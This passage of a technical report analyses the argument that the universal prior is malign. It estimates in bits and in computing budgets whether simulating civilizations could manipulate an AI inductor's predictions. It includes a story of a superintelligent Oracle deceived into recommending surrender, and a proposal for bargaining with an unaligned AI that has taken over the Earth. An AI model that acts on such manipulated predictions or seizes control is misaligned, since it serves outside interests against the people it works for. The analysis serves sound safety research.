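Christiano accepted Cohen's point that no guess can beat the true probabilities, but thought it didn't settle the matter, because the manipulators don't need to find the one machine they live in. Many machines contain them and read their universe in different ways. The machines that print their record only need to have more total weight than the machine that prints it for the ordinary reason. Their output channel should be compared with a camera whose builders never considered how a program might read it.

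None of the 3^80 rules in Cohen's example would print a camera's data either. A camera stores its bits as magnetization or electric charge in hardware on a moving planet, so a program needs many extra states to read them. Christiano arbitrarily supposed that a fraction 2^−1000 of all output rules read one particular camera. Perhaps 2^−600 of them read the highest-energy events in the universe. The manipulators would then have a 400-bit advantage, even though any single rule they chose would almost certainly be the wrong one.

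In the Game of Life, a file on a hard drive would be scattered across cells in a pattern that only people who know how hard drives work could interpret. The manipulators could write the same file in one cell over successive steps, near the cells that were alive at the start, or in many places and encodings at once. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a plausible rule for reading a camera that had no simpler counterpart for reading something a sophisticated civilization controlled.

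He also offered a test, by which the manipulators probably have an overwhelming advantage if they devote a larger share of their universe to manipulation than the inductor's universe devotes to cameras, and do so for a larger share of history. Manipulators living in our own universe could easily pass. Ten billion 10-gram cameras weigh 10^8 kilograms, about 10^−45 of the ordinary matter in the observable universe. A civilization in a universe of the same size could exceed that share with transmitters weighing a little more than an aircraft carrier in total. Cameras have existed for about 200 years, so in a universe ten times as old as ours, the transmitters would have to run for more than 2,000 years.

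The test assumes that reading rules find things roughly in proportion to how much of the universe those things occupy. Simple rules might instead favour early times, central places or extreme events, and the placement of the transmitters would then matter more than their total mass. Christiano called his conclusion tentative and said new considerations could overturn it, though he thought nearly all the known ones favoured the manipulators.

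Cohen thought the manipulators' programs should be compared with his own direct program, which samples important data without simulating any inhabitants, rather than with the camera. The manipulators send a mixture of many inductors' records, so their programs also need bits to select the record from our camera. The direct program needs the same bits, so they cancel. The comparison then depends on how many bits it takes for a civilization to send the mixture and how many it takes to generate the mixture directly.

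### Cohen's estimates in bits

Cohen gave a numerical range for each side. Each range is his 50% interval for the estimate he would reach after thinking for an hour and writing out his reasons.

| What the program has to specify | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization emerges | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The civilization guesses well about an output it can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
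| It decides to imitate important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| It decides to deviate | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Total for the manipulators** | **96 bits** | |
| **Direct program for the anthropic update** | **30 bits** | 18–100 |

On these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it has about 7 × 10^19 times the weight, and the inductor would be almost completely safe from manipulation.

Christiano asked whether the 40 bits referred to the simplest channel that an advanced civilization could control with modest resources. Cohen answered that requiring the channel to be controllable might account for only 1 to 5 bits. The rest were needed for the civilization's guesses to be right, including its guess about how the program would turn a physical signal into bits. But thinking in Christiano's terms led Cohen to lower his estimate to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60. That reduces the manipulators'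 total to 81 bits and the direct program's lead to 51 bits.

The ranges are wide enough to reverse the result. With the revised figure, the manipulators' lowest numbers add up to 44 bits, fewer than the direct program's highest number of 100. But Cohen said his ranges were fairly correlated, so combining one side's lowest numbers with the other's highest is misleading. The manipulators lose by 26 bits if everything is at the low end and by 87 if everything is at the high end.

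Christiano objected more to the structure of the comparison. Cohen's direct program can scan many possible universes for important decisions, while the manipulators' program has to specify one universe, one silent channel and one correct guess. Christiano proposed replacing the first three rows with a program that also scans many universes, looking for a pattern that a civilization could engineer. It might select the string that appears most often, or the one in the highest-energy experiments. He thought it extremely likely that some such pattern was easier to describe than "an important prediction that someone would want to influence".

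Cohen agreed that scanning would save the manipulators a lot of bits. He tentatively guessed that the two scanning programs were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He pointed out that a program looking for beacons also has to turn their physical form into bits, and that it may find several that disagree. He also warned that a broader category isn't necessarily easier to describe. For example, "primes" is probably a simpler description than "numbers with fewer than six factors", although every prime has fewer than six.

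For the fourth row, Christiano also argued that if the program scans for a feature that hardly ever occurs unless a civilization makes it on purpose, most of what it finds comes from civilizations that have already decided to influence the prior. The program can therefore skip most of the 15 bits for that decision. The next table applies these arguments to Cohen's numbers, using 15 bits as the largest advantage for an engineered pattern.

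| Assumption | Manipulators | Direct program | Manipulators' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's first estimates | 96 bits | 30 bits | −66 bits |
| His revised guess about the channel | 81 bits | 30 bits | −51 bits |
| Both programs scan, at equal length | 50 bits | 30 bits | −20 bits |
| The engineered pattern is 15 bits simpler | 35 bits | 30 bits | −5 bits |
| The scan also skips the decision to imitate | 20 bits | 30 bits | +10 bits |

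The manipulators have the larger share of the prediction only in the last row, where it would be 99.9% if no other programs had weight. Switching to scanning programs changes the result more than any single estimate in Cohen's list. The switch seems fair, because a program that can search many universes for one kind of thing can search them for another. The last two steps depend on how long a program must be to describe an important prediction and how long one must be to describe an engineered pattern, and nobody has written either program.

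The direct program also has to contain a version of the universal prior, since Cohen's design samples strings in proportion to their weight in it. Christiano had argued in 2016 that describing a computational model within itself usually takes more bits than describing the simplest universes it can run. Cohen replied that the manipulators' program has the same difficulty. A universe with an advanced civilization must also be able to support general-purpose computers, and he thought that universes that organize themselves into simple computations were at least as common as those that produce life. But a universe that could support such a computation might not start it on its own, and a direct program would have to specify an arrangement that starts it.

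## How large a share of its resources the attempt would take

The supercomputer El Capitan, which led the world ranking through 2025, would need more than 17 billion years to perform 10^36 operations, Bostrom's higher estimate for simulating all human minds, by the figures in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026). The planet-sized computer Bostrom describes could do it in a millionth of a second. Whether manipulating the prior would take a large share of a civilization's resources therefore depends on how much matter, energy, time and computation it can use in its home universe (its *accessible resources*).

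In a universe like ours, the amount of computation a civilization can do depends on how much matter it can reach, how much usable energy it gets from that matter and how long it can keep its computers running. Dividing the total energy by the energy each operation uses gives the total number of operations. The share is the number of operations the attempt needs divided by that total.

### A planetary computer for a billion years

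Bostrom's figure of 10^42 operations per second comes from Robert Bradbury, who imagined surrounding a star with shells of computers. Gurses calculates it by dividing 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, by 10^−16 joules per operation. Although such a computer has only the mass of a planet, it uses so much of a star's power that a civilization can't run many of them around each star.

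A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds. In that time the computer performs 10^42 × 3 × 10^16 = 3 × 10^58 operations.

A blind search might need 10^12 detailed examinations to find one decision worth influencing, based on Xu's frequencies. If each examination meant simulating the whole mental history of a species like ours, the search would take 10^48 operations, or about one part in 30 billion of this budget. Finding a hundred such decisions would take one part in 300 million. An exact replay of the observable universe would take 10^120 operations, which is 3 × 10^61 times the whole budget.

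Humanity is a long way from having such a computer. Its energy supply averaged 1.9 × 10^13 watts in 2025, about a five-trillionth of what Bradbury assumed, and El Capitan uses about 160,000 times as much energy per calculation as Bradbury's computer would. But the energy supply could grow quickly. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes machines that take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. The first square kilometre of panels powers the mining of material for more panels, so the output grows exponentially, and under the paper's assumptions, taking the whole planet apart takes 31 years.

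### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physics allows much less than 10^−16 joules per operation. The basic limit, Landauer's limit, applies to erasing information. Resetting a memory cell to 0, whatever it held before, turns two possible states into one. The entropy the cell loses must go elsewhere, and it normally leaves as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 joules per bit erased, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

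At 300 K, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. At 2.7 K, the present temperature of the cosmic microwave background, it is 2.6 × 10^−23 joules. If each operation erases one bit, Bradbury's 10^26 watts could support 3.5 × 10^46 operations per second at room temperature, 35,000 times his figure.

No working computer can reach the limit. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) notes that any erasure completed in a finite time gives off more heat than the limit, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) adds that some quantum memories also take more energy to erase. Very cold computers also need a much larger surface to shed their heat, because a cold surface radiates very little. Gurses calculates that a sphere giving off 10^26 watts needs a radius of 1.3 × 10^11 metres at 300 K, slightly less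 than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 3 K it needs 2.3 × 10^15 metres, about a quarter of a light year.

### How much matter a civilization can reach

A civilization can gain far more by reaching other stars than by improving its computers. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far self-copying probes could travel before the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. The probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and 4.1 billion at 99% of the speed of light. Each probe has to deliver only about 30 grams of machinery, which builds everything else from local material. Launching the whole fleet takes as much energy as the Sun puts out in 24 minutes to six hours, depending on the type of rocket. If the machinery weighs 500 tonnes instead, the launch takes up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still a short time for a civilization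 that plans to last a billion years.

The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the event horizon, the greatest distance that light leaving us now can ever cover, at a redshift of about 1.8, or roughly 16 billion light years. The fastest probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation reach about 13 billion light years, which is consistent with this newer figure.

The table compares four budgets with three tasks. The first three budgets assume one planetary computer around every star, running for a billion years, and 100 billion stars per galaxy. The fourth uses all the mass that the fastest probes could reach, which *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates at 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms, 85% of it dark matter. It assumes that the civilization converts all of this mass into energy and uses it to compute at 2.7 K with one erasure per operation,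 which nobody knows how to do.

| Budget | Operations | Search using plausible histories (10^48) | The Earth in full physical detail (4 × 10^92) | Exact replay of the observable universe (10^120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 3 × 10^58 | 3 × 10^−11 of the budget | 10^34 budgets | 3 × 10^61 budgets |
| One galaxy | 3 × 10^69 | 3 × 10^−22 | 10^23 budgets | 3 × 10^50 budgets |
| 4.1 billion galaxies | 10^79 | 8 × 10^−32 | 3 × 10^13 budgets | 8 × 10^40 budgets |
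| All reachable mass as energy | 8 × 10^91 | 10^−44 | 5 budgets | 10^28 budgets |

Whether a civilization counts as rich depends on the task. Here it does if the task takes at most a billionth of its budget, an arbitrary threshold. To be rich enough for the search, a civilization needs a thirtieth of the planetary computer's 3 × 10^58 operations. It needs 10^43 times that budget for the Earth in full detail, and 3 × 10^70 times for the exact replay. A civilization with one star is therefore rich if plausible histories will do, but even one that controls everything reachable in a universe like ours is not rich enough for an exact replay.

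The physical resources the attempt would need are also small compared with these totals. Dai's trillion full-scale copies of a planet would use about 2 × 10^−11 of the planets and other solid matter within reach. Signalling the whole record with explosions as powerful as merging black holes would take 24 million suns, or one four-thousandth of a galaxy's stars.

These shares assume that the survey can finish. If *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* is right that it can't, no share of the civilization's resources would be enough.

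### Computing without erasing

The fourth row assumes that every operation erases a bit, but a civilization could avoid most erasures. A reversible computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and runs the calculation backwards until its memory is blank. Sandberg and colleagues explain that such a computer needs energy only to prepare its memory, write the output and correct errors. Writing a record of 8 million bits takes at least 2 × 10^−14 joules at room temperature, a negligible amount. The fourth budget would supply enough energy for an exact replay if the civilization erased no more than one bit per 10^28 operations.

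Memory is harder to economize on. According to *Natural Intelligence* (2025), the universe's operations so far can have involved up to 10^120 bits. Sandberg and colleagues think a supercluster, a large group of galaxy clusters, could store about 10^69 bits in practice, because matter is made of atoms. Waiting gives a civilization more operations but no more memory. It could recompute parts of the simulated universe as needed instead of storing them, but that would take vastly more operations. This supports Vazza's conclusion that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one.

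### Computing now or later

Sandberg and colleagues argued that a civilization should save its energy until the universe has cooled. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the background temperature will fall from 2.7 K to about 10^−30 K in 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then erase 10^30 times as many bits. If this is right, a civilization that surveys other universes today gives up 10^30 times as much computation later. Even the search in the table that needs few resources would then be a serious sacrifice.

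Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in this argument. A civilization can put a computer's entropy into any matter that is not yet in equilibrium, such as a hot body beside a cold one, instead of the microwave background. An engine running on the temperature difference can clear the computer's memory until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can clear depends on how far from equilibrium the matter was at the start, not on the background temperature.

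The resource the civilization uses up is therefore negentropy, the amount by which the entropy of matter falls short of its maximum. Erasing one bit of memory takes one bit of negentropy at any date. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting has no benefit until the civilization has taken control of all accessible matter and used up that matter's internal differences. Until then, a simulation takes the same share of the total supply whether it is run early or late.

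### A billion billion years of effort

Christiano called "a billion billion years of effort" a tiny fraction of a civilization's energies, but he didn't define a year of effort. If it means a year's work by one planetary computer, the total is 3 × 10^67 operations, a billion times as many as a civilization with one star could perform.

A galaxy with 100 billion such computers could finish the work in ten million years, which is 0.1% of the roughly ten-billion-year lifetime of a star like the Sun. All 4.1 billion reachable galaxies could do it in 21 hours if the work divided perfectly, but it wouldn't, because research depends on earlier results and a message takes hundreds of millions of years to cross a supercluster. The single galaxy is the more realistic case, and 0.1% is a small share but not a tiny one. To reduce the share to a billionth, the civilization would need about a million galaxies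 that could each do a separate part of the research.

Christiano's other reason for expecting a small share is that only civilizations in the largest universes, for example the largest 1%, have to take part. Restricting the argument to 1% of the weight loses about 6.6 bits.

With those bits, a program could produce a far larger universe. The number 10^1000 takes hardly any more bits to write down than 10^100, so two programs of nearly the same length can produce universes of very different sizes. In the Game of Life, a civilization that spreads at a constant speed controls an area proportional to t² after t steps, so the total number of cell updates available to it up to then grows as t³. By step 10^40 that total is around 10^120, before allowing for the inefficiency of computers made out of cells. A civilization that lasts long enough there may therefore need only a small share of its computing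 resources for an exact replay that is impossible in our universe.

Christiano's argument still holds only if these large universes produce life and a single civilization can use much of what its universe contains. Our own universe is far larger than the part anyone in it can reach.

### What a late date costs in bits

A civilization that needs 10^40 steps to become rich will start transmitting late, and the program that reads its output has to find the right moment to start reading. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, following Demski, lists this among the obstacles for Adversaria and concludes that intelligent life there probably has to evolve fairly quickly.

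According to *The Observer World* (2026), about 8 × 10^60 intervals of the Planck time, the natural unit of time in fundamental physics, have passed since the Big Bang, and picking out an arbitrary one takes 203 bits. Each doubling of the time since the Big Bang adds one bit. Picking out a moment 1.4 trillion years after the Big Bang therefore takes about 7 more bits than picking out one today, and a moment 10^33 years after it takes about 76 more.

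Waiting can be worthwhile despite the lost bits. Suppose a civilization has a constant supply of power, and C in the entry condition rV > C is the share of its total resources that the attempt would take. If it transmits at an arbitrary date twice as late, it loses one bit, which halves r. But its total resources have doubled, which halves C, so the two effects cancel. In the Game of Life, total resources grow eightfold with each doubling of the date, so waiting helps. In our universe, a civilization that already controls everything it can reach has a fixed stock of negentropy, so waiting loses bits without adding resources.

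*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* replies that "sample starting at <large number>" is hardly more complicated than starting at 0, because some large numbers have short descriptions. But among all the dates up to some limit, at most about one in a thousand has a description ten bits shorter than an arbitrary date needs. The civilization therefore has to wait for a date with a short description instead of transmitting as soon as it is ready.

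The wait need not be long, because powers of two are simple dates and the next one is at most twice the current step number. For dates around 10^40, using a power of two saves more than 100 bits compared with specifying an arbitrary date. The civilization has to set aside enough resources to survive until then, but in the Game of Life its total budget grows while it waits.

Waiting for a step number with an even shorter description would not be worthwhile. Numbers of the form 2^(2^k) have such descriptions, but the next one after 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) is 2^256 (about 10^77). A civilization ready at step 10^40 would have to maintain itself 10^37 times longer to save about 4 bits. Xu also mentions busy beaver numbers, the largest numbers that programs of a given length can print before stopping. They have extremely short descriptions for their size, but they grow faster than any computable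 function and no general method can calculate them, so a civilization waiting for one might not know when it had reached it.

### What else the resources would buy

Xu and X4vier point out that the manipulators could use their computers for things they value at home. Sandberg and colleagues argue that more computation helps with nearly all goals, such as happiness or knowledge, so a civilization is unlikely to have capacity it has no use for. The uses it gives up are the *opportunity cost* of the attempt, which can be large even when the attempt takes a minute share of its resources.

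The search in the table takes 10^48 operations, one part in 30 billion of a single planetary computer's computing budget. By Bostrom's higher estimate of the operations needed to simulate the mental history of humankind, the same computation could simulate that history 10^12 times. With 100 billion people in each history, that is 10^23 human lives. In X4vier's example, the manipulators could instead run happy copies of themselves, so the search would mean running roughly 10^23 fewer copies.

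The value the attempt sacrifices depends on how the civilization values additional resources. Let R be its total resources and c the amount the attempt takes. If every additional happy life is as good as the last, the value of resources is proportional to R, say uR, and the attempt sacrifices uc. This doesn't depend on R, so a civilization a million times richer sacrifices just as much. If value instead grows with the logarithm of R, as k ln R, the attempt sacrifices about kc/R, which depends only on the share of resources it takes, c/R.

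Christiano's appeal to the largest universes works best for civilizations of the second kind. For the first kind, a large universe makes the attempt possible but doesn't reduce the resources it takes. They would have to weigh the value of the influence against the 10^23 lives, however small a share of their resources the attempt took.

Christiano requires only that some inhabitants of the large universes care about small ones, and the attempt would take a larger share of their resources than of their whole civilization's. If they own a millionth of the civilization's resources, a project that takes 3 × 10^−11 of the total takes 3 × 10^−5 of theirs, which they could easily spare. But a project that takes a thousandth of the total, like the billion billion years of effort in a single galaxy, would take a thousand times what they have.

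Some civilizations might refuse on moral grounds, even with plenty of computers to spare. The survey simulates real histories, including their wars and famines, and the simulated people may be conscious. Bostrom considers the possibility that advanced civilizations come to regard such simulations as wrong because of the suffering in them, though he doubts that all would agree. For a civilization that held this view, running the survey could mean causing the suffering in up to 10^12 histories like ours.

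## What influence over a decision is worth

To apply the entry condition rV > C, a civilization has to estimate V, the value to it of completely controlling one prediction. V depends on how much the decision determines, how closely the inductor follows its own predictions, and who else is trying to influence those predictions. To gain control, the manipulators first build up weight by predicting accurately, then use it up when they deviate from accurate prediction.

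### Gaining weight

Let q be the distribution of records used in important decisions, with each record weighted by its importance. Christiano argued in 2016 that no distribution has a lower average log loss on those records than q. Suppose 70% of the records continue with a 1. Giving 1 a probability of 70% results in an average loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.10 bits for a probability of 90% and 1 bit for 50%.

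If the manipulators' output follows q, the logarithm of their share of the prior therefore holds steady or rises, on average, as inductors observe more data. The share can't exceed 100%, which limits the rise. Christiano guessed that manipulators might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, counting only programs that do something interesting. A share that starts at a billionth can grow by at most 30 bits.

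This is an average over all the targets and may not hold for a particular inductor. The intended model for one camera already contains the bits that locate the camera, whereas the manipulators' output is a mixture of many records and loses weight whenever the data rule some of them out. Cohen added that the result covers only civilizations that control their whole output and have made it follow q. A civilization that copies q imperfectly also loses an amount equal to its excess log loss, which could cancel the gain.

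### Using it up

An inductor that observes the true bit eliminates every program that printed a false one, as in the toy example. The manipulators then keep influence over it only through the channels they didn't use to lie.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that manipulators have no freedom to lie in the long run, because given enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. He noted that this guarantee fails if the world reacts to the inductor's predictions. Christiano replied that manipulators can save their lies for important decisions on which the inductor gets no feedback, or gets it too late to recover. That seems right to me, but it leaves fewer decisions worth influencing, since manipulators gain little from one that the inductor can soon reverse.

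An inductor choosing between two actions predicts the results of both but observes the results of only the one it takes, so some false predictions are never tested. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that a program could make false predictions about the action that the inductor is unlikely to choose. If the inductor rejects the action because of those predictions, the manipulators get what they wanted and their program keeps its weight.

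An inductor that gets feedback can be deceived only a small number of times. In a comment on Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Christiano considered an AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation, and thought it might make tens of thousands of errors. He called that a failure of learning, and hoped the AI would learn after the hundredth error. A user of the universal prior would learn even faster. Odds of 100,000 to 1 are a lead of about 17 bits, and each lie believed with probability 50% uses up one bit when it is exposed, so the lead allows only about 17 such lies.

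### Leverage

*Leverage* is the value gained by influencing a decision, per unit of resources spent influencing it. According to Arbital, a distant superintelligence might gain control of everything a young civilization could ever reach, in exchange for the much smaller resources needed to simulate that civilization's AI.

Manipulators could gain a lot of influence from a relatively small simulation, because a civilization may make its most important decisions while it still lives on one planet. They need to simulate only the history up to that point, but the decision can determine what happens to billions of galaxies afterwards.

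The table divides the computing that a decision might settle by the computing the manipulators use on it, based on figures from earlier sections. This assumes that they gain complete control and value computing in the inductor's universe as highly as computing at home.

| What the manipulators compute for each decision | Operations | Leverage if it settles one star's computing (3 × 10^58) | Leverage if it settles 4.1 billion galaxies' computing (10^79) |
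|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor and its observations, for ten years | 3 × 10^25 | 10^33 | 3 × 10^53 |
| All human minds, with coarse surroundings | 10^36 | 3 × 10^22 | 10^43 |
| A blind search through 10^12 such histories | 10^48 | 3 × 10^10 | 10^31 |
| An exact replay of the observable universe | 10^120 | 3 × 10^−62 | 10^−41 |

If simulating plausible histories is enough, the manipulators' leverage is so large that errors of a factor of a billion hardly matter. The leverage disappears if they need an exact replay, because they then have to simulate the whole universe and not just the planet.

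This is a problem for Christiano's suggestion that civilizations in the largest universes will manipulate the prior. A civilization that can run an exact replay already has more than 10^120 operations available in its own universe. Control over another 10^79 would increase its total by less than one part in 10^41, and gaining that control would take far more than 10^79 operations. It would need some other reason to care about the inductor's universe, such as wanting to prevent suffering there.

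Arbital mentions a method that takes even less computation: making the AI expect simulations without running any. A reply beneath the entry argues that an AI with a good enough model of the superintelligence would recognize the bluff, so the superintelligence would have to run the simulations. Bluffing could work only on an inductor that guesses what programs print, because the universal prior itself depends on what they actually print.

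### Probability and stakes

Matolcsi tells a story about leverage in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*. Humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of their choice ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

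By ordinary reasoning, war looks better, because the humans would win and the demands are unjust. But simulating an Oracle as it makes a momentous prediction takes little compute, so there could be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. The Oracle concludes that it is probably simulated, and probably by somebody who wants to influence real Oracles. It estimates that human values are unusual and that the aliens' values are more common, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. In their simulations, they would show the President disappointed after a war and contented after a concession. The Oracle therefore predicts that giving in will please the President, and the humans lose their territory.

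Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for each real one. A real Oracle's decision settles the future of many planets, while a simulated Oracle's settles only what happens in a small simulation that may end soon. Using the table's figures for illustration, a one-in-a-million chance of settling 10^79 operations is worth 10^73 operations, while a simulation of human history contains only 10^36. Somebody who weighs the stakes should act as if the situation were real, even if they believe it almost certainly isn't. Matolcsi says he would bet that way himself.

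The simulators would lose their leverage if they responded by raising the stakes inside the simulations, for example by promising a share of their own universe to those who comply. If there are n simulations for each real decision, each promise must be worth at least 1/n of what the real decision-maker gives up. All n simulated decision-makers comply, so the simulators have to hand over at least as much, by the decision-maker's reckoning, as they gain. Manipulation using few resources works on an inductor that acts on predicted observations, but much less well on one that weights each possibility by how much depends on it.

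*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a bargain of the second kind. If humans kept control of their AI, they would later simulate young AIs that had just taken over a world, and give ten planets in the real universe to any that left its humans alive. A real AI that had taken over the Earth could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to give up one planet for the chance of ten.

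The leverage here, counted in planets, is a tenth or less. Matolcsi accepts this because he cares more about the people on one threatened planet than about filling ten extra ones, and he admits that it is a bad deal for anyone who values all planets equally. Each surviving civilization also has to give up more planets if humans rarely keep control. If they keep it in one history out of a thousand, each surviving civilization has to run about a thousand simulations, and give up about 10,000 planets, to make the AI think it is as likely as not to be in a simulation.

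The AI could lose much more if sparing the humans delayed its expansion. With a one-year delay, it would lose about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of what it could reach, by the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation. Matolcsi allows for a larger loss if rival civilizations are expanding too, and suggests that people might offer one part in ten million, which is about 1,500 galaxies on Ord's figures. A manipulating civilization would have to offer compensation on this sort of scale unless it could deceive its target, in which case it would need only the computing resources in the table.

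### How many decisions to target

Leverage is the return on a single decision, but a civilization with a large lead can influence many. Let R be the weight ratio it would have if it aimed at one inductor only. If it divides its weight equally among N inductors, it loses log₂ N bits at each, and the weight ratio at each is R/N. Its share of each prediction is R/(N + R), so its total influence, counted in fully controlled predictions, is

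NR / (N + R).

With a 40-bit lead, R is 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. Spreading over a billion targets uses 30 of the 40 bits and still leaves a share of 99.9% at each. When the number of targets, N, equals R, the share at each falls to one half. Beyond that, each new target adds less and less to the sum of the shares, which never exceeds R.

A civilization that starts behind gains almost nothing by spreading across more targets. If R is 1/1,000, one target gives it 0.000999 of a prediction, and any number of targets gives it less than 0.001. Christiano described the same divide in his exchange with Cohen. He said the manipulators control every important prediction if their channels have more weight than a direct program for sampling important predictions. With less weight, they might capture a few, but only a tiny fraction unless the two weights were very close.

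The rest of this calculation is the report's own. Suppose each target is worth V and takes k in resources, leaving aside the one-off costs. The net gain is

V · NR/(N + R) − kN.

One more target adds about VR²/(N + R)² to the benefit and k to the cost. Setting these equal gives the best number of targets:

N = R(√(V/k) − 1).

The share at each target is then √(k/V). If a decision is worth 100 times what it takes to influence it, the manipulators should aim at 9R targets and accept a 10% share at each.

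Under the formula, a civilization should do nothing if V is less than k. But it can also randomize whether to make the attempt, as in the earlier net-gain model, and choose that probability together with the number of targets. When V is below 4k and RV is at least 4k, the best policy is then to act with probability V/(4k) and aim at RV/(4k) targets, which always gives a share of exactly one half. If RV is below 4k, the best number of targets is one. The table assumes a 40-bit lead.

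| V/k | Probability of acting | Best number of targets | Share at each | Net gain before one-off costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 2.7 × 10^9 | 50% | 6.9 × 10^6 k |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 50% | 6.9 × 10^10 k |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 50% | 1.1 × 10^12 k |
| 100 | 1 | 9.9 × 10^12 | 10% | 8.9 × 10^13 k |

Real targets would differ in value, so the manipulators need a rule for choosing among them. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's rule, which is to choose at random in proportion to something like each target's importance, multiplied by the weight that the inductor's prior gives the manipulators. For a civilization far ahead at all its targets, the method above gives a flatter rule, in which the weight on each target is proportional to the square root of its importance. A decision worth 100 times as much should get only about ten times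 the weight, because the manipulators already control nearly all of it. For the same reason, they should spend less effort on an inductor whose prior strongly favours them than Christiano's rule implies.

### What reduces the return

There may be fewer targets than the manipulators would ideally choose. If they have a trillion-fold lead but can find only a thousand suitable inductors, they will control all thousand almost completely and have no use for the rest of their lead. Suitable inductors may be scarce because, as nostalgebraist points out, practical users would prefer fast programs.

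The argument that civilizations would manipulate the universal prior may reduce the number of decisions made with it. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu considers what happens if people everywhere notice the danger and refuse to use the prior. Nobody would then gain anything by manipulating it. Xu thinks the prior might still be used in a universe with so much computing power that somebody could start making decisions with a close approximation as soon as anyone thought of the idea, before anyone had thought of the danger.

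An inductor may also make a prediction and not act on it. The President might overrule the Oracle, or the humans might have been about to give in anyway, and in both cases the manipulators gain nothing. At the other extreme, Xu reports Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could use the universal prior to construct a utility function (a complete ranking of outcomes) and let it control the entire future. The prediction would then determine the decision, and V would be as high as possible.

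The manipulators can also misjudge which decision serves them because, as nostalgebraist pointed out, they have to forecast far ahead. Suppose an action would help or hurt them by the same amount, depending on events they predict correctly 60% of the time. They would push the right way 60% of the time and the wrong way 40%, so on average they would get a fifth of the value they would get with perfect forecasts.

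Rival civilizations reduce the return further. X4vier expected each civilization to get a "pretty measly influence", because many others in similar universes would have opposing values. Xu discusses a stronger version of this argument, in which equal numbers push every decision in each direction, so their efforts cancel and no civilization bothers. He answers that weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. Civilizations with different values will also care about different decisions. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes Dai, who adds that an inductor would have good reason to work out which way the simulators are pushing instead of assuming that their efforts cancel.

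Rivals can want the same decision. Matolcsi suggests that they would all like the inductor to hand power to an AI that estimates what possible simulators value and serves those values. Each would get part of the result instead of fighting the others for all of it.

Most of these discounts are small compared with the leverage in the first table. If the inductor follows the prediction one time in a thousand and a hundred rivals share the influence, a leverage of 10^31 falls by a factor of 100,000, to 10^26. But if no suitable inductors exist, the return is zero.

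### Whether entry leads to domination

Christiano's general answer to X4vier's point about measly influence was that if few civilizations manipulate the prior, a newcomer can get a lot of influence, so more will join. If many do, the prior is already malign. He agreed that returns would eventually fall too low to attract anyone else, but expected manipulators to hold a large majority of the weight by then.

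A simple model, again the report's own, shows when this follows. Suppose m civilizations take part, each with a weight ratio of r, a cost of C and its own aims. Each gets a share of r/(1 + mr), and newcomers join until that share is worth only C. The combined share of all the manipulators is then

1 − C/(rV).

Manipulating civilizations hold a majority of the weight only if rV, the gain to the first to join, is more than twice C, the cost of joining. If rV is only slightly more than C, entry stops while the intended model still has most of the weight, and if rV is less than C, no civilization joins.

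If the manipulators bargain, as Christiano expects, and divide the gains as a single group, they stop earlier, because each newcomer takes part of its influence from the others. Their combined share is then 1 − √(C/(rV)), which is a majority only if rV is more than 4C.

| rV/C | Combined share if they compete | Combined share if they bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% |
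| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

The entry argument therefore fails when costs are high, unless the lead is large enough to compensate. For an exact replay with a leverage of 10^−41, competing manipulators would each need a lead of about 137 bits to get a majority. The largest lead in the table based on Cohen's estimates was 10 bits.

Manipulators might also fail to dominate the prediction even if manipulating it took few resources. The universal prior's programs and weights are fixed, so high returns can only lead more of the existing civilizations to take part. The model instead assumes an endless supply of newcomers, as in a market where anyone can open a shop. In Cohen's first estimates, the manipulators were 66 bits behind his direct program, and 20 of those bits came from the decisions to imitate important data and to deviate. If every civilization able to try did so, the manipulators would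 recover those 20 bits but still be 46 behind, and would account for about one part in 70 trillion of the prediction.

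## A complete estimate and what would reverse it

The entry condition, rV > C, is easier to use across a whole estimate if we take logarithms and work out the civilization's margin:

margin = log₂ r + log₂(V/C), in bits.

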